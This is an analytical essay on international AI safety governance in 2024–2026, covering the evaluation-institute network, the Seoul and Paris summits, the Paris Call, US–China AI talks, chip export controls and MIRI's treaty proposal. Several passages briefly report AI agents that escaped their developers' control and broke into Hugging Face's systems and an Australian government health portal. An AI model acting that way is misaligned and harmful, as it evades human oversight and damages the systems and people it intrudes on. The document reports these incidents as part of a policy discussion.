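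In 2026 the group still listed all ten members, including the United States, and it completed its first guide to best practice around a meeting in Seoul. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says that the guide builds on existing publications, most notably one by NIST, the American standards agency. This gave the American government a reason to stay that had little to do with safety, because testers in other countries would be learning methods close to its own.

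Technical work probably helped the network survive, because it gave officials something to do together that their ministers had no reason to forbid. But the network never required members to test a particular model or act on a bad result, so its survival is weak evidence of commitment. The United States is not even among the participants listed in the Australian account of the language exercise.

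What the members gave up is harder to identify, because the network had no power over developers under its old name either. They mainly gave up safety as the network's purpose. If the network accurately measured a dangerous ability and then did nothing, people could fairly say it had failed at safety, even though it had done its job as a measurement network. The agreed principles set no threshold at which a model is too dangerous to release. They include transparent reporting, but when the White House stopped the American centre's publications in June 2026, the network had no means of holding its largest member to that principle.

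### From Seoul to the Paris Call

Companies also agreed at the 2024 Seoul summit to develop concrete risk thresholds and evaluations of their models' capabilities, as Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* recounts. According to Olson's *Paris AI summit’s pinky promises aren’t enough to keep us safe*, large developers committed at Seoul and at the earlier Bletchley Park summit in England to testing their systems with the new network of institutes.

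The next summit, in Paris in February 2025, was supposed to build on these promises, but according to Transformer it ignored them. President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of investment there, and the organisers gave an international scientific report on AI safety only a side event. About 60 countries signed a vague final statement, compared with 29 at Bletchley and 11 at Seoul, according to CSIS's *France’s AI Action Summit*. The United States and Britain refused to sign. The Americans reportedly objected to the statement's emphasis on multilateralism, diversity and the environment, while the British thought it said too little about national security.

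The Seoul promises still had some effect. Many of the companies kept publishing safety frameworks, and seven months after Olson suggested that governments turn the promises into requirements, California's legislature partly did so. But the summits themselves had no staff to check on the companies between meetings, and each new host could change the subject.

Macron returned to AI safety on 9 November 2026 with the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six signatory governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, and four research and advocacy groups also signed. The British and Japanese leaders and the US Treasury Secretary attended the meeting, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos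 y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), but their countries are not on the Canadian list. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that China, Google and Meta did not sign.

Under the Call, developers are to disclose their models' known risks, let qualified outsiders evaluate the models, and be able to shut them down. Governments are to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including cross-border harm, and to set up confidential channels for whistleblowers. Both are to share early warnings of serious incidents. The signatories also agreed to publish non-sensitive test results in a standard format and gave the international network a role in making results comparable. This is a modest example of an existing institution making a later agreement easier to write.

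The text leaves out most of what would make it enforceable. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French president's office specified no timetable or sanctions. Developers promise to comply strictly with standards that "competent national authorities" establish or recognise, which means little for an American company if the American government sets none. In Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*, Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, said he had nothing against the contents, but that such promises had failed before when nobody followed them up.

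Even the two governments' published texts differ slightly. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists verification among the areas that need urgent results, but the Canadian version of the same sentence leaves it out. This may be only a late edit, but verification would let signatories know whether the others were keeping their commitments.

In September 2026 twenty countries, including Canada, Germany, South Africa and Turkey, said that United Nations members should explore creating an institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and call states together when AI crossed a capability threshold. On the same day President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Karadeglija, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*, 2026). The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, hopes that leaders will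 ratify a global agreement at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027. Several leading AI companies helped Britain draft ten principles, which King Charles launched in December. Freedom Bunker's *'Little Time To Lose'* (2026) reports that none of the companies formally signed them.

Few of the states most eager for an international regime have leading AI developers. They share the danger but have little development they could offer to stop, so they would give up little by signing, and their signatures would reassure nobody about the race among the leading developers. That race depends mainly on the United States and China.

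### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Kraus recalls that President Biden and President Xi Jinping had already agreed to limit AI's role in decisions about nuclear weapons, and that their officials had held talks on AI in Geneva. In a July 2025 speech, China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a global framework for governing AI and complained that controls and monopolies would make AI "an exclusive game" for a few countries and companies (Cairns, 2025, *China pitches global AI governance group as the US goes it alone*). China therefore wanted any such framework to provide access to chips as well as safety.

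Xi visited the White House in September 2026 and called for AI to remain "under human control". Trump had already posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that "our guardrail is the DOJ" (Department of Justice). The Los Angeles Times article *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI* (2026) describes Trump's post as ruling out negotiations on limits.

The United States and China agreed on a regular dialogue about AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the American one says "super intelligence" where the Chinese one says "AI". The White House had said that both sides agreed to use the American term. More importantly, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz,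 2026) notes that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account, they promised greater cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that they announced no major breakthrough. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act on its own in "major military actions", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Rediff also quotes a vaguer account from Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. Neither country can easily see whether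 a person is really making the decisions inside the other's command system, so the promise Bessent described provides little assurance without some form of inspection.

### Chips as leverage

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its controls on AI chips. Chinese companies had been using advanced American chips in data centres in third countries without having to import them. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* describes the new rule as an attempt to stop this. After the talks, Bessent said the United States would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, according to Rediff.

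Chip controls are often described as leverage over China, which they can be only if the United States offers to relax them in return for something. It has not publicly said that it would do so if China tested its models properly or admitted inspectors. Trump has suggested allowing sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced. That timing depends on the age of the chips, not on anything China does about safety.

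A penalty gives a country a reason to join a safety agreement only if joining lets it avoid the penalty. Suppose a country would lose progress worth 20 by joining and gain benefits worth 15. If only outsiders suffer a penalty of 10, the country loses 5 overall by joining and 10 by staying out, so it joins. If the penalty applies whether it joins or not, it loses 15 by joining and 10 by staying out, so it stays out.

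The controls may still make the world safer by slowing Chinese developers. But they could also make those developers less careful, if companies that fall behind are more tempted to take risks, as the race experiment discussed earlier suggests. The controls also risk provoking retaliation. The Straits Times reports that China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, and that China's suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire later in November.

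### The argument that rivalry defeats rules

Reddy (2026), in *Why AI Governance Keeps Prioritising Speed Over Safety*, describes a loop that could keep any agreement weak. States that feel threatened refuse binding commitments, so their agreements are weak, and nobody trusts a weak agreement to restrain anyone. Each state stays as insecure as before and has just as much reason to refuse the next commitment. A second loop runs inside each country, where insecurity leads to investment and then to more capable AI, which makes the other side feel less secure.

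A weak agreement could even do harm, as Hédoin's two-person game shows. In the game, each player acts rightly only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do so. Suppose two governments each start with 30% confidence that the other will hold back, and a vague declaration raises this to 40%. Both keep racing. Each sees that the other has raced despite signing, so its confidence may drop below 30%. An agreement with inspections that raised confidence to 60% would have let both hold back.

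The loop is plausible, but the record only partly supports it. The United States and Britain refused to sign the statement at the 2025 Paris summit, while China signed, contrary to Reddy's claim that the two most capable states walked away. France's turn away from safety began before Trump's election, and Kraus links it to the government's hopes for Mistral, a French company. This looks more like industrial lobbying than fear of a foreign rival. The Biden administration tightened chip controls while holding talks with China, so rivalry does not rule out negotiation.

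Reddy also accepts that visible harm can slow the loop, because the public then demands oversight and governments respond, though usually late. Something like this happened in 2026, when the September summit followed weeks of public alarm about agents that had escaped their developers' control.

### The argument that both governments share a stake

Neither the US nor China wants an AI system to start a crisis by accident. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* gives the example of an autonomous system that triggers a cyberattack or disrupts critical infrastructure without anyone intending it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, and the one that entered an Australian government health portal, showed that such a cyberattack is possible. According to a US official cited by the Los Angeles Times, concern was also growing in China over whether either government could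 contain the technology.

This fear is a good reason to have an incident channel. If an American company's agent shut down a Chinese hospital, Washington would want Beijing to know that it was an accident, and Beijing would want to know before deciding how to respond. Both sides gain from the call even if neither trusts the other to slow down, so the channel could be self-enforcing without solving the larger problem. But it might fail when it was needed, because a government that had attacked deliberately would also claim it was an accident. The caller would therefore need to share some evidence. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the channel's durability would depend on how the two sides protected such information.

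Triolo also pointed out that both governments would first need rules requiring their own companies to report serious incidents. An American official can't warn Beijing about an escaped agent if the developer has not told anyone in Washington. The United States has a gap here, because the reporting rules in California's law did not cover the attacks of 2026.

A shared fear of losing control does less to support limits on development. Each government may think that its own developers are careful and that the danger comes from the other's, in which case the fear is a reason to stay ahead. Even if both would prefer to slow down together, each would need to see what the other was doing. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might be close to the most the two countries could agree on, because China is close enough to the lead to believe it can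 catch up. Other experts were content with a modest start. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University said the most realistic goal was to discuss how each side sees the risks and what it can do about them at home.

The shared-stake argument therefore seems right about accidents but so far unproven about the race. The September agreement fits this reading, since it gave both countries a way to talk about accidents without limiting what either could build.

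### Rewarding members or restraining outsiders

If states lack a stake in a regime, its founders can give them one by offering benefits to members. They can also try to deny non-members what they need to build dangerous AI, so that their decision to stay out matters less. Most serious proposals combine the two approaches, as the Montreal Protocol did with its fund and its trade ban, but they differ greatly in which states they would admit.

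At the G7 summit in June 2026, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind proposed an AI coalition led by the United States. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic and Google DeepMind CEOs push for US-led global AI coalition* reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted countries to cooperate on safe access to advanced models and on chip trade rules that excluded China. Access would benefit a country such as Canada, which has AI companies but none at the frontier. But the plan would give no stake to China, the outsider whose restraint would matter most.

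The summit also showed how unreliable that benefit could be. Days earlier, the Trump administration had barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, and the company had taken them offline to comply. Macron called the decision "strictly nationalist" and said France would increase funding for its own AI industry in case cooperation broke down, according to KSAT's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI* (2026). Each time a government withdraws access to show its power, the countries that depend on it have more reason to build a substitute. In Greif and Laitin's terms, their dependence is a quasi-parameter, which tends to weaken when a government exploits it.

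The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposes a much more drastic treaty that would include China from the start. Its researchers believe that superintelligence built with present methods would probably kill everyone, so the treaty would halt its development. Members would gather their advanced chips in monitored data centres. They could use the coalition's computing power for approved purposes, and richer members would help poorer ones with the costs. Non-members would get no advanced chips, and members would ban imports of AI services from them.

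The plan depends on the fact that only a few companies can make these chips. American firms, mainly Nvidia, design most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of them, and only ASML in the Netherlands builds the most advanced machines that TSMC needs. If the United States, China and their close allies were all members, no outsider could easily replace this supply. The plan would be far weaker without China, which is already trying to copy each step.

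Computing power in a monitored data centre is a better reward than a shipment of chips, because the coalition can switch it off. Members would lose access if inspectors caught them cheating, which would give them a reason to comply as well as to join, as the threat of expulsion does in the worked model. MIRI's proposal would also discourage leaving, by requiring a departing state to spend 12 months helping to disable its large clusters.

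The hardest states to deal with are those that neither reward nor exclusion can move. MIRI would let the coalition answer a forbidden project with sanctions, then cyberattacks, then the seizure or destruction of its hardware. It cites North Korea and Iran as precedents for dealing with such states. But North Korea built nuclear weapons despite severe sanctions, and MIRI says that a single reckless project would be enough to undo everyone else's caution. By that standard, a regime that prevented violations no better than the nuclear weapons regime would fail. Attacking a nuclear power's data centre could also start the kind of crisis that the incident channel is meant to prevent.

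Starting with rewards seems better, because they can attract a state that does not yet believe the warnings, while coercion works only if the coalition already includes the countries that could resist it. The coalition would still have to place some restraints on outsiders, since a country that cared only about winning would refuse any reward that required it to slow down. These restraints would be much easier to defend if any outsider could escape them by joining, an option China does not have under the American chip controls.

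### The four questions

1. Who gained a reason to defend the rules? The testing institutes did, since the network gives them shared methods and a role in later agreements such as the Paris Call. Some leaders now use their institutes in diplomacy too. Britain offered AISI's expertise at the Paris meeting, and Japan's prime minister cited her own country's institute afterwards. No comparable group yet depends on the channel between the United States and China.

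2. Did that reason come from the institution or from outside it? The common methods came from the network. The urgency behind the Paris Call and the American talks with China came mostly from the incidents of 2026. The talks also depended on two leaders who wanted to protect a tariff truce that was due to end on 10 January 2027.

3. Did the support hold when compliance became costly? These agreements have hardly asked for anything costly. The network kept its members after it had dropped the word safety, and the United States tightened its chip controls in the same week as the Shenzhen talks without breaking any promise to China.

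4. Who had no stake? China had none in the network, which it does not belong to, or in the coalition that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind proposed. Google and Meta stayed out of the Paris Call. Most poorer countries would suffer from a global accident but have no chips or leading developers to bargain with, and Kenya is the only African member of the network.
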